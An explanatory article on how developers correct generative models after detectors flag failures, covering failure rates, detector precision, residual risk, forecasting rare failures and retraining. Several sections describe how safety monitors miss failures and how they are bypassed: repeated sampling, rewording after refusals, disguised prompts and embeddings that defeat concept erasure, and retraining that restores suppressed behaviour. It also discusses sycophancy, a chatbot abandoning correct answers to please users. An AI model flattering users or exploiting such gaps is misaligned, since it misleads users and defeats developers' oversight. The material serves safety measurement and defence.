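# Correcting generative models after a risk is detected: methods, and whether they remove risks or only reduce them

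## What can be changed once a risk score flags a model's outputs?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, code or actions after training on a large collection of examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use generative models of language, image generators turn written descriptions into pictures, and software agents use a language model to choose actions, such as running a command or sending an email. All of them sometimes produce results their developers do not want, such as invented facts, instructions for a crime, a picture that repeats a stereotype, or a deleted file. A recurring kind of unwanted output is called a failure mode. Developers look for failures with detectors, which give each output a number called a risk score. When the scores indicate a problem, developers make a change, called a correction or mitigation, to the model or the system around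 it.

How much a correction can achieve depends on how often the failure happens and on how well the detector picks it out.

### A failure has a rate

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), samples one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise, so different noise leads to a different picture. Both kinds of model define a probability distribution over outputs for each input, and each output is one sample from it. In a language model, a setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, and at temperature 1 it samples from the probabilities as computed.

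So for a given request the useful question is how often the model fails. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, write this rate, for a query $c$, as

$$Q(c) = \Pr_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}\left[h(x; c) = 1\right]$$

where $x$ is an output drawn from the model $p$, and $h$ is a detector's verdict, equal to 1 if the output is harmful. They took 313 harmful requests from a public test set, none of them disguised to trick the model, and put them to five small open models that had all had safety training. With one greedy answer per request, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, it produced at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. (That is not the share of harmful answers, which was far smaller: a request counts even if 9,999 of its 10,000 answers were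 fine.) Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, had the same 1.6% on single answers but reached 63.9%, so two models that look equally safe on one draw can differ in how often they fail over many.

Rare failures happen regularly when a model handles enough queries. If a model receives a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will give one harmful answer a day on average, and at least one on about 63% of days. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues found that the largest elicitation probability in a sample grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures at up to a thousand times the query volume they had tested.

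The instability shows up even with far fewer draws. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four open models 876 harmful requests 20 times each, varying the temperature and the random seed (the number that starts the random draws). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not get the same outcome (refusal, partial answer or full answer) every time. In Llama 3.1 8B, outcomes varied most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for the few requests about self-harm. These models are small, and the rates may differ in larger ones, but a single refusal is weak evidence about any model that draws its answers at random.

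### Detectors, scores and thresholds

Developers have traditionally used a trained classifier to decide which outputs count as harmful. They label thousands of outputs as safe or unsafe under a written policy, then train a small model to reproduce the labels. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, the policy itself is never part of the classifier's input, so the classifier has to infer the rules from the labelled examples, and developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. OpenAI's alternative is a judge, a language model that takes the policy and the content together, reasons through them in text and gives a verdict. Developers can change the policy without retraining the judge. However, the judge needs more computation, and safety reasoning alone used as much as 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's recent launches. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier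 trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the judge.

Developers usually check both against human raters, who also disagree with one another. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that pairs of clinicians rating chatbot answers to people in distress reached the same conclusion 71% to 77% of the time. Judge models differ too. In Larsen's study, two of them agreed on 89.1% of the answers that both had labelled, and changing the judge alone lowered the share of unstable requests for Llama 3.1 8B from 32% to 27.3%.

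An output is flagged when its score reaches a chosen threshold. Angell and colleagues used a judge that gives one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases (harmful outputs that are not flagged) but increases false alarms (harmless outputs that are). Unless the scores separate harmful from harmless outputs perfectly, no threshold eliminates both errors.

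*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer can set the threshold to limit false alarms. Its monitor reads an answer while the model is still producing it and raises an alarm the first time the safety score falls below the threshold. The developer uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps false alarms under a chosen limit. The limit then holds for live traffic as long as that traffic resembles the examples.

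A well-chosen threshold cannot make up for a poor score, though. The monitor caught nearly every harmful output when it used a detector fine-tuned for the test data, but fewer than 80% when it used Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier from Meta, on a different set of conversations. The gap was wider when Schirmer and colleagues monitored a model's solutions to mathematics problems. At a false-alarm rate near 30%, a dedicated checking model caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while the generating model's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, caught about half.

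A detector that scores one output at a time can also miss some failures, because the signs of risk may be spread over many messages that each look ordinary. OpenAI describes conversations about self-harm that follow this pattern.

### When most flags are wrong

Harmful outputs are usually rare, so even a good detector can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose a model produces a million outputs, of which 100 are harmful. A detector that catches 95% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 95 harmful outputs and 9,999 harmless ones.

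| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,094 flagged outputs, 95 are actually harmful, or about one in 106. The detector's recall (the share of harmful outputs it catches) is 95%, but its precision (the share of its flags that are correct) is only 0.94%. Precision is this low because harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by about ten thousand to one, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces far more false flags than correct ones. OpenAI illustrates the same problem with a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. That rate is realistic for chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, although that estimate counts signs in the conversation, not harmful answers.

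A lower false-alarm rate greatly increases the share of flags that are real. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter for live chatbot traffic in which a first stage that uses little compute passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, built from Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5. The whole system refuses 0.05% of production queries. If 0.05% were the false-alarm rate in the example above, the detector would raise about 500 false flags instead of 9,999, but still only 95 of its 595 flags, or 16%, would be real.

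Suppose a developer trains the model to avoid all 10,094 flagged outputs without checking them first. More than 99% of these examples are harmless outputs mislabelled as harmful. The detector flagged them because they resemble harmful ones, as a warning about mixing cleaning products or a murder scene in a crime novel might. A model that learns to avoid them will become evasive on those subjects, and the 95 real cases will have little effect. The five harmful outputs that the detector missed won't be in the training data. If it missed them for a shared reason, perhaps because they were in a language that its own training examples lacked, the correction will include no examples of that kind of failure.

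The obvious remedy is to have a person or a slower judge review flagged outputs before they enter the training set. A small team can read ten thousand flagged outputs by hand, though nobody could read the full million. OpenAI says it does something similar with software in domains such as biology and self-harm, where a fast classifier with high recall selects content and a reasoning model reviews it. In the example, a second detector with the same error rates, but independent errors, would keep about 90 of the 95 real cases and only 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be real. The gain would be smaller if both detectors made mistakes on the same borderline outputs.

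The raw flag count is also a bad measure of success. If a correction made all 100 harmful outputs harmless, the detector would still flag 1% of the million outputs, and the count would fall from 10,094 to 10,000. A correction that only taught the model to avoid alarming words could halve the count without preventing any harm.

### Where a correction can act

Most of a model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine its output probabilities. Training sets them in stages. In pre-training, a language model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. The resulting model imitates its data, including the bad parts. Supervised fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning,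 the model generates its own answers, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely than the others. Developers can use a risk score directly at this stage, as a penalty in the reward.

A developer who has confirmed a failure can act at any of these places:

- In the training data, the developer removes harmful material before training or adds examples of the wanted behaviour.
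- In the weights, the developer trains the finished model further, or edits the numbers directly, to make the unwanted output less likely.
- In the internal activations, the intermediate values that the model computes on the way to each token, the developer adds or subtracts something while the model runs and leaves the weights alone.
- In the instructions, the developer rewrites the standing text that precedes every user's request.
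- At the output, a filter blocks or replaces an answer whose score crosses the threshold, often alongside a similar filter on incoming requests.
- Through access, the provider limits who may use the model and which tools the model may operate.

Changing activations is the least familiar of these. In the method Angell and colleagues describe, the model is run on a set of harmful examples and a set of harmless ones, and its activations at some layer are averaged for each set. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a list of numbers called a steering vector. Adding a larger multiple of this vector to the activations pushes the model more strongly towards harmful answers, and subtracting it should push the model away from them. Angell and colleagues used the vector to estimate how often the original model fails, not to correct it. The steered model fails often enough to study,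 and they weight each of its outputs by how likely the original model was to produce it. This let them estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The European Union's code of practice for providers of general-purpose models includes many of the same measures. According to a summary by a law firm, BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code's examples include filtering the training data, changing the model's behaviour, opening access in stages and giving other companies tools to manage the risk in their own products. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports, citing the International AI Safety Report, that developers commonly combine several measures so that one can catch what another misses.

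A provider can add or remove an output filter in an afternoon, but the filter protects only people who use the model through the provider's own system. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without it. A change to the weights is included in every copy made afterwards, but it takes more work and can alter behaviour that the provider didn't intend to change.

### From flag to retest

In practice, developers correct models in a cycle. Once outputs are flagged and the flags are checked as described above, developers look for what the confirmed cases have in common and where the behaviour comes from. For example, a chatbot that endorses a user's delusions might have learned to do so from rewards that favoured agreement, or its standing instructions might tell it to be supportive at all times. If the instructions are the cause, developers can rewrite them without retraining the model.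 After making the correction, they retest the model and monitor it once it is in use.

OpenAI's account of its work on conversations with people in distress follows the same pattern, in five steps: define the harm, begin to measure it, check the definitions with outside experts, mitigate the risk, and keep measuring. The definitions are detailed guides to good and bad answers, which OpenAI uses both to train the model and to track its performance. The expert check is important because an error in the guides would corrupt both the correction and the measurement. To mitigate the risk, OpenAI trained the model further, sent sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, widened access to crisis hotlines, and added reminders to take breaks.

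Retesting a corrected model on live traffic alone gives unreliable error rates because relevant conversations are so rare, so OpenAI also tests on conversations it selected because the model was likely to fail on them. These tests show improvement clearly, but OpenAI warns that their error rates do not describe ordinary use. Ideally, the retest is held out, meaning that nobody used its examples to design or train the correction.

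Monitoring then catches what the retest missed, along with whatever changes after release. Users find new phrasings, and a later update may undo an earlier fix. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has companies that sign it recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their mitigations work. The way risk is measured can also change. OpenAI expects to keep refining its guides and cautions that future figures may not be comparable with past ones.

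### An early worked case

In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) went through most of this cycle on a scale small enough to follow in detail. They counted a model's output as a failure if its score differed by more than a fixed amount from the score of the output a person would want. They then searched for conditions that produced large gaps in image classifiers, text summarisers and one image generator, Stable Diffusion v1-4.

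The tests of the image generator, Stable Diffusion, used 21 base prompts with blanks for an attribute, a profession and a place. Each blank had three possible words, giving 27 combinations. One resulting prompt asked for a unique scientist brainstorming new ideas in a corporate office. A second, smaller neural network learned by reinforcement which combinations to try, with larger rewards for worse failures. It made wide jumps across the combinations to find regions where the model failed. For the classifiers, whose inputs could be changed by degrees, such as by rotating or darkening a photograph, it could also take small steps to find where a region began. This search found 85 failures in Stable Diffusion, compared with 18 to 31 for random search and four variants of simpler strategies.

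During the search, people scored images for quality and for bias in attributes such as gender and skin tone, and these roughly 1,000 scores formed the reward. The search found similar failures when it used an automatic measure of how badly image and prompt matched. Afterwards, a user looked at a map of the failures and chose which ones to fix, usually between one and four. The user can draw on information that isn't available to the search, such as where the model will be used. In the paper's example, a detector for self-driving cars fails equally in snow and rain, but a user in a tropical city needs to fix only the rain failures.

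Sagar and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the combination with the highest failure probability. They used another image generator, DALL-E 3, to make equal numbers of pictures of men and women for the relevant prompts. They then trained Stable Diffusion on these pictures using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The ratio of men to women in the model's pictures for those prompts fell from 1.65 to 1.16, or from about 62% men to about 54%. Images too poor to judge became 43% less common.

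Some of the bias remained, and fine-tuning changed the combination most prone to failure from an artist in a research centre to a scientist in a corporate office. The summarisers behaved similarly. One had failed most when a random word was missing from its input, and after fine-tuning on that case, it failed most when a random word appeared twice. AlexNet, an old and inaccurate image classifier, had so many failures that fixing the worst one did not ensure any overall improvement. These models are long out of date, and the gender figures do not apply to current image generators. The same group soon extended the search in *LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024), with more algorithms and with rewards from a language model.

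The 2024 paper's formal test for a reduced failure compares the average gap before and after fine-tuning, but only on the conditions the user chose. The paper warns that other failures may increase in the meantime, and proposes fine-tuning again on the new worst case. When the team did this repeatedly with the summarisers, the failure again moved to other conditions.

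## What is the difference between removing a failure and reducing it?

When Sagar and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, its pictures for a few prompts became less skewed towards men, and the worst failures moved to another prompt. A developer might want to claim much more after such a correction, for example that the bias no longer appears in any picture, or that nobody could bring it back with further training. People might call any of these outcomes a fix, but each needs its own evidence.

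### Five claims about a correction

Suppose a chatbot has given some users instructions for making a toxic gas, and its developer has retrained it on the flagged conversations. The developer could then make any of five claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The failure is rarer on the flagged inputs. To show this, the developer sends the flagged requests to the old and the new model, many times each, and compares the rates. A model that had merely memorised those requests would pass.
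2. The failure is rarer on new inputs of the same kind. This needs a held-out test, with requests from the same source.
3. The failure is rarer on shifted inputs, such as requests in another language, requests late in a long conversation, or requests about a different gas. The developer has to state which shifts the test included, since no test can include all of them.
4. The failure is absent even when people try to provoke it. Here the testers need to know about the correction, search for inputs that defeat it and adapt to the model's answers. The result means little unless the developer also reports how hard they tried.
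5. Further training does not bring the failure back. This needs a recovery test, in which someone retrains the model a little, perhaps on harmless text or on a handful of gas recipes, and checks whether the instructions return.

A correction reduces a failure if it makes the failure less frequent on whatever inputs the developer tested. It removes the failure if nobody can produce it within a stated range of inputs and later changes to the model. If the chatbot resists every attempt to extract the instructions but gives them again after an hour of retraining, the correction has only suppressed them.

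When a language model samples from its full set of probabilities, calling a failure "absent" has to mean, in practice, that it is too rare to find with a stated amount of effort. Such a model gives every possible token some chance, so no text has a probability of exactly zero.

Searches for failures can also overstate or understate the risk, as Jones and colleagues point out. A program that optimises prompts may find one that triggers a failure but is so strange that no user would ever send it. If the program finds nothing, it may have searched the wrong kind of input or got stuck before reaching the worst prompt. A single prompt that triggers the failure disproves the claim that it has been removed, but how far an unsuccessful search supports that claim depends on the quality of the search.

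Not every developer needs the fifth claim. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are published, but users who can reach a model only through the provider's service can't retrain it unless the provider sells fine-tuning. The provider's own updates also count as further training.

### Residual risk

Engineers who work on physical products rarely claim to have removed all risk. *Safety aspects* (2014), also called Guide 51, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, is written for people who put safety requirements into standards for any kind of product. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and residual risk as the risk that remains after measures to reduce it.

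Those measures can either eliminate a hazard or reduce a risk. A manufacturer eliminates a hazard by replacing a poisonous solvent with water, and reduces a risk by putting a childproof cap on the bottle. An output filter is like the cap. Deleting the gas recipe from the model's weights would be like replacing the solvent, if the deletion worked. Whether it would work depends on the methods for erasing knowledge and concepts.

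Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, all products include hazards and therefore carry some residual risk. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on society's current values. ISO and IEC advise against using "safe" as a label, preferring "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", for example, because people are likely to take the label as an assurance that there is no risk.

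The guide has manufacturers consider a product's intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning misuse that results from readily predictable human behaviour. People predictably try to talk chatbots out of refusals, so a failure rate measured only on direct requests leaves out part of the residual risk.

NIST, the US standards agency, takes a similar view in *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. It warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some incidents and failures cannot be eliminated and the attempt may waste scarce resources. But where severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, NIST wants development and deployment to stop until the risks can be managed. It also wants providers to document residual risks so that users know about them, and cautions that risks measured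 in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use.

A residual rate covers only the failures that somebody thought to measure. *Residual Risk*, in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, reproduces a note from ISO's general vocabulary of risk that residual risk can contain unidentified risk. The rate also depends on whose protective measures are in place. *Residual risk* (2013), in the IEC's online dictionary Electropedia, distinguishes the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user's. For a generative model, the designer might measure the rate for the weights alone, while a company that builds a product on the model might add a filter and get a lower rate.

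Risk depends on how severe harmful answers are as well as how often they occur. If a correction prevents nine in ten harmful answers but the remaining tenth contain the most detailed instructions, the risk has fallen by less than 90%.

### What zero observed failures shows

Suppose the developer tests the corrected chatbot 3,000 times and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the $n$ tests are independent, the chance of a completely clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

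$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives, for small drug trials, the exact form of the upper bound on a failure rate when no failures have been observed. Statisticians approximate the 95% bound as 3 divided by the number of tests. They call this the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At ten million uses a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures a day. The developer would need three million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million, and even that rate would allow ten failures a day.

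The actual failure rate may well be far below the bound. The bound means that a model with a failure rate of 0.1% would still pass all 3,000 tests about one time in twenty. If the original chatbot failed at a rate of 0.1%, a correction that did nothing would have the same chance of a perfect retest. Partial improvements are even harder to detect. Halving the rate from 0.1% to 0.05% would lower the expected number of failures in 3,000 tests from 3 to 1.5, a difference that chance alone can easily produce.

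Drug safety has the same problem with side effects that no patient in a trial happened to suffer. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators have companies use the rule of three for such side effects, although it can overestimate their frequency. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who see a report of zero events to ask how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long.

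Both questions also apply to models. If the detector catches only a fraction $r$ of failures, $n$ outputs without a flag give an upper bound of $3/(rn)$ on the failure rate. For 3,000 outputs, the bound is 0.125% if recall is 80% and 0.2% if recall is 50%. If the detector can't read a certain language, a clean result gives no information about failures in that language, however many tests the developer runs.

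The number of tests can also be misleading, because the rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble actual use. A developer might reach 3,000 tests by writing 30 requests and rewording each one 100 times. If the rewordings of a request tend to pass or fail together, the evidence is closer to 30 tests than to 3,000, and 30 tests without a failure give a bound of about 10%. Drawing 3,000 answers to a single request gives a tight bound for that request but almost no information about any other.

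### Many attempts at a small rate

A user who wants a harmful answer can keep asking. With a failure rate of $p$ per attempt, the chance of at least one failure in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance over 1,000 attempts is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

| Failure rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
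| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The value of a tenfold reduction depends on whether the failure is accidental or someone is trying to cause it. If a chatbot invents drug doses a tenth as often, it misleads a tenth as many people. But someone who is deliberately trying to get a dangerous recipe, and needs it only once, just has to make about ten times as many attempts, which a short program can do for them. The provider can make this harder by limiting attempts or closing the accounts of people who keep trying, but not if the user runs the model on their own computer.

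This table treats the failure rate as fixed, but it differs greatly between requests. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Someone who rewords a request after each refusal may therefore find a version that gets a harmful answer much more often than the first.

### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

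Counting failures loses information, because a request that the model answers harmfully once in 500 tries usually looks the same as one it never answers harmfully when each is sampled only once. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each request's elicitation probability, $p$, which is the chance that a sampled answer is harmful, and extrapolate from the highest values.

They first convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out the very small probabilities and rises as $p$ rises. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries with a score above $\psi$. For the highest scores, extreme value theory (the branch of statistics that deals with maxima) suggests that the logarithm of this share falls roughly along a straight line:

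$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Here $a$ is negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. They then set $S$ to $1/n$ to get $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$, the score that about one query in $n$ will exceed, and convert that score back into a probability.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the fitted line rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in queries. The forecast for the riskiest query is then about 1.5% among 10,000 queries, 8% among 100,000 and 21% among a million, even though no test query had a probability above 0.1%.

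Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 2024 versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. Some missed by far more, so the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

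In most of these tests, the team measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers. In a smaller test that sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

The team also forecast the chance that at least one of $n$ queries produces a harmful output, $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the chance that query $i$ does. That chance could be high even when no single query was likely to fail, because many small probabilities add up, so searching for one bad prompt would miss the risk.

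All of these forecasts assume that live queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test how the forecasts perform when the two distributions differ.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identified three sources of error in such forecasts. Noise from relying on a few high scores usually makes the forecast too high. If the true scores bend away from the straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. The most dangerous error arises when live traffic contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes the model likely to comply with a harmful request. A test set of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion live prompts will contain about a hundred. The line is then fitted only to ordinary prompts, so the forecast can be much too low.

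Schwarzer and Niekum also found that forecasts on real data were too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights. They used prompts that people had sent to a chatbot and that the dataset marks as toxic, and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used a sample of 250 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 2,050, only about eight times as many. The forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 60. So the mostly good results on dangerous substances, where one model wrote all the queries from similar instructions, may not hold for the more varied prompts that people write.

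A correction can make this problem worse. If the developer retrains the chatbot on flagged requests of a common kind, the highest scores in the test set will fall, and so will the forecast. But the risk from a rare kind of request that was never flagged may not have changed, and the forecast will then be less accurate. Even training that lowers every score by the same factor doesn't change the shape of the tail, so it may not fix a forecast that was too low.

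Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small test group and a large group that stands for live use, measure how badly the first predicts the second, and adjust the weights to shrink that error. They allow only adjustments that also lower the risk scores, so that the model doesn't become predictable by becoming worse. In a game in which the model must never reveal a password, this cut the squared forecast error on held-out inputs by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only lowered the risk. Both methods reduced the worst-case risk by about the same amount. This is a proof of concept on a toy task, but it shows that a developer can work on making the remaining failures more predictable as well as reducing their number.

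### Reporting each rate separately

A single figure such as "the failure fell by half" leaves out which inputs the developer used, how users reached the model and what else the correction changed. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models*, propose a format that keeps these apart for image generators. They treat risk as the probability of a yes/no event, namely that a picture shows a given concept:

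$$R(k, m, \chi; D, \pi) = \Pr\left[E_k(x) = 1\right]$$

Here $k$ is the concept, $m$ the model, $\chi$ the route of access, $D$ the set of inputs and $\pi$ the intervention, if any. $E_k(x)$ equals 1 if an automatic judge finds concept $k$ in picture $x$. If the judge finds the concept in 12 of 50 pictures, the estimated risk is 0.24. Changing any of the five labels gives a different risk, which the developer has to measure separately.

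The study used three versions of Stable Diffusion and 64 concepts: 16 related to people's identities, 16 sensitive for copyright, 16 unsafe (such as nudity) and 16 harmless. It compared two routes of access. One was an ordinary written prompt. The other was a learned embedding, a list of numbers that takes the place of a word in the prompt. A user can compute one from a few pictures of a person or a style, without changing the model, and so ask for a concept without naming it. For every combination, Xu and colleagues made 50 pictures with the same 50 random seeds. (For a single concept this is a small sample: by the rule of three, no hits in 50 pictures would still allow a rate of about 6%.)

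For the oldest model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, the study gives these shares of pictures with the concept:

| Concepts | Prompts, before | Prompts, after | Embeddings, before | Embeddings, after | Attack prompts, after | Disguised attack prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Copyright | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Unsafe | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

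After the intervention, 13% to 16% of pictures made from prompts and 26% to 33% of those made from embeddings still showed the concept (a measure called residual reproduction). Both are roughly half the earlier rates or less, so the intervention reduced the failure. But embeddings still produced the concept in 29% of pictures on average, almost as often as written prompts had before the intervention (32%). Testing with prompts alone would not have shown how often embeddings still produced the concept.

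Xu and colleagues separately report bypass, the share of pictures that show the concept when the prompt is an attack on the corrected system. Disguised attacks succeeded in 17% to 21% of pictures, so the concepts were not absent. Undisguised attacks produced the concept slightly less often than ordinary prompts did. All the attacks came from fixed templates, so someone who adapted to the model's responses might succeed more often. The study used shifted prompts only before the intervention and did not retrain the corrected model, so it offers no evidence on whether the correction holds under either condition.

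The paper does not identify the intervention behind these figures. It describes a fixed condition that covers the whole system but doesn't list its parts, so the intervention could have been an edit to the weights, a filter or a combination. The rates therefore aren't evidence for or against any particular method of erasing concepts, and another developer couldn't repeat the correction.

Third, Xu and colleagues measured how much less often 20 additional harmless concepts appeared after the intervention, and averaged the losses across concepts. With standard prompts, the average loss was 0.031 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.016 for SDXL, the newest of the three models. With disguised prompts, it was larger, at 0.049 and 0.027 respectively.

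These small numbers are hard to interpret. Even before the intervention, the judge found the 16 harmless concepts of the main set in only 7% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from prompts. If the 20 additional concepts were equally rare, a loss of 0.031 would mean losing nearly half of their appearances. But the measure counts every fall and treats every rise as zero, so chance alone makes it positive. With 50 pictures per concept and a true rate of 7%, two independent samples would show an average loss of about 0.02 without any intervention. Reusing the random seeds should lower that figure, but some of the reported loss may still be noise.

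Every rate in the study also depends on the judge, a model called CLIP that scores how well a picture matches a description. If the judge wrongly finds the concept in a share $\alpha$ of the pictures without it, and misses it in a share $\beta$ of the pictures with it, then a true rate $R$ appears as

$$R_{\text{obs}} = \alpha + (1 - \alpha - \beta)R$$

Suppose the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates are both 10%. A concept that never appeared would then have a measured rate of 10%. Measured rates of 32% before the correction and 14% after it would correspond to true rates of 27.5% and 5%, a much larger reduction than in the measured rates. The measured rates can also overstate the reduction, if the correction changes the pictures so that the judge misses the concept more often but people still recognise it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the judge's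 errors are the same before and after the correction.

The risk scores also need calibration before anyone can read them as probabilities. A risk score is calibrated if the concept is present in about 30% of the pictures that score 0.3, about 60% of those that score 0.6, and so on. Xu and colleagues sorted pictures into ten bands by score and measured the gap between the score and the share of pictures in which human labels confirmed the concept. They then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more pictures. The average gap for the raw scores was 0.091 to 0.176. A correction curve fitted to 2,688 human-labelled pictures reduced it to between 0.039 and 0.081 when tested on other pictures. The curve was fitted to a mixture of standard, shifted and disguised inputs, so one fitted to standard inputs alone might not work as well on shifted or disguised ones.

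Calibration matters most to a developer who acts on a threshold. In one set of pictures from disguised inputs, calibrating the detector's scores changed the decision for 16.9% of the pictures at a threshold of 0.60. Xu and colleagues present this figure as a measure of how sensitive the decisions are to calibration, because they had no independent record of which decisions were right. A developer who recalibrates the detector between the first test and the retest could see the number of flags change sharply even if the model had not changed.

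## Does retraining on flagged failures carry over to new inputs?

Developers who retrain a model on flagged failures want the failure to become rarer on unflagged requests too, including requests of a different kind. But training only adjusts the weights to do better on the training examples, so its effect on other inputs depends on what the model learned from those examples. In experiments from 2026, sets of examples that all showed correct behaviour differed greatly in how much they improved behaviour on other inputs.

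### How a flag becomes a training signal

Suppose a chatbot answers a question correctly, the user objects, and the chatbot abandons its answer to agree with the user. Researchers call this failure sycophancy. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects the flagged conversations and has a person or a model write a better reply to each, one that politely keeps the correct answer. Training then lowers the loss

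$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ the corrected reply, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ the probability that the model gives to token $t$ of the reply after all the earlier tokens. The loss falls as the corrected reply becomes more likely. The flagged reply doesn't appear in the formula, so training makes it less likely only as a side effect.

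Preference training uses both replies. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, give an example for sycophancy in which the model itself writes the two replies under contrasting instructions. One reply stands by the answer ($y_w$) and the other gives in ($y_l$). The method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, lowers the loss

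$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ (0.1 in the example) is a scaling factor. The loss falls when the good reply gains on the bad one, compared with the original model. Only the difference matters, so both replies can become less likely while some third, unwanted reply takes their place. A proposal that Chen and colleagues reprint cites a case in which preference training on a small dataset cut a model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

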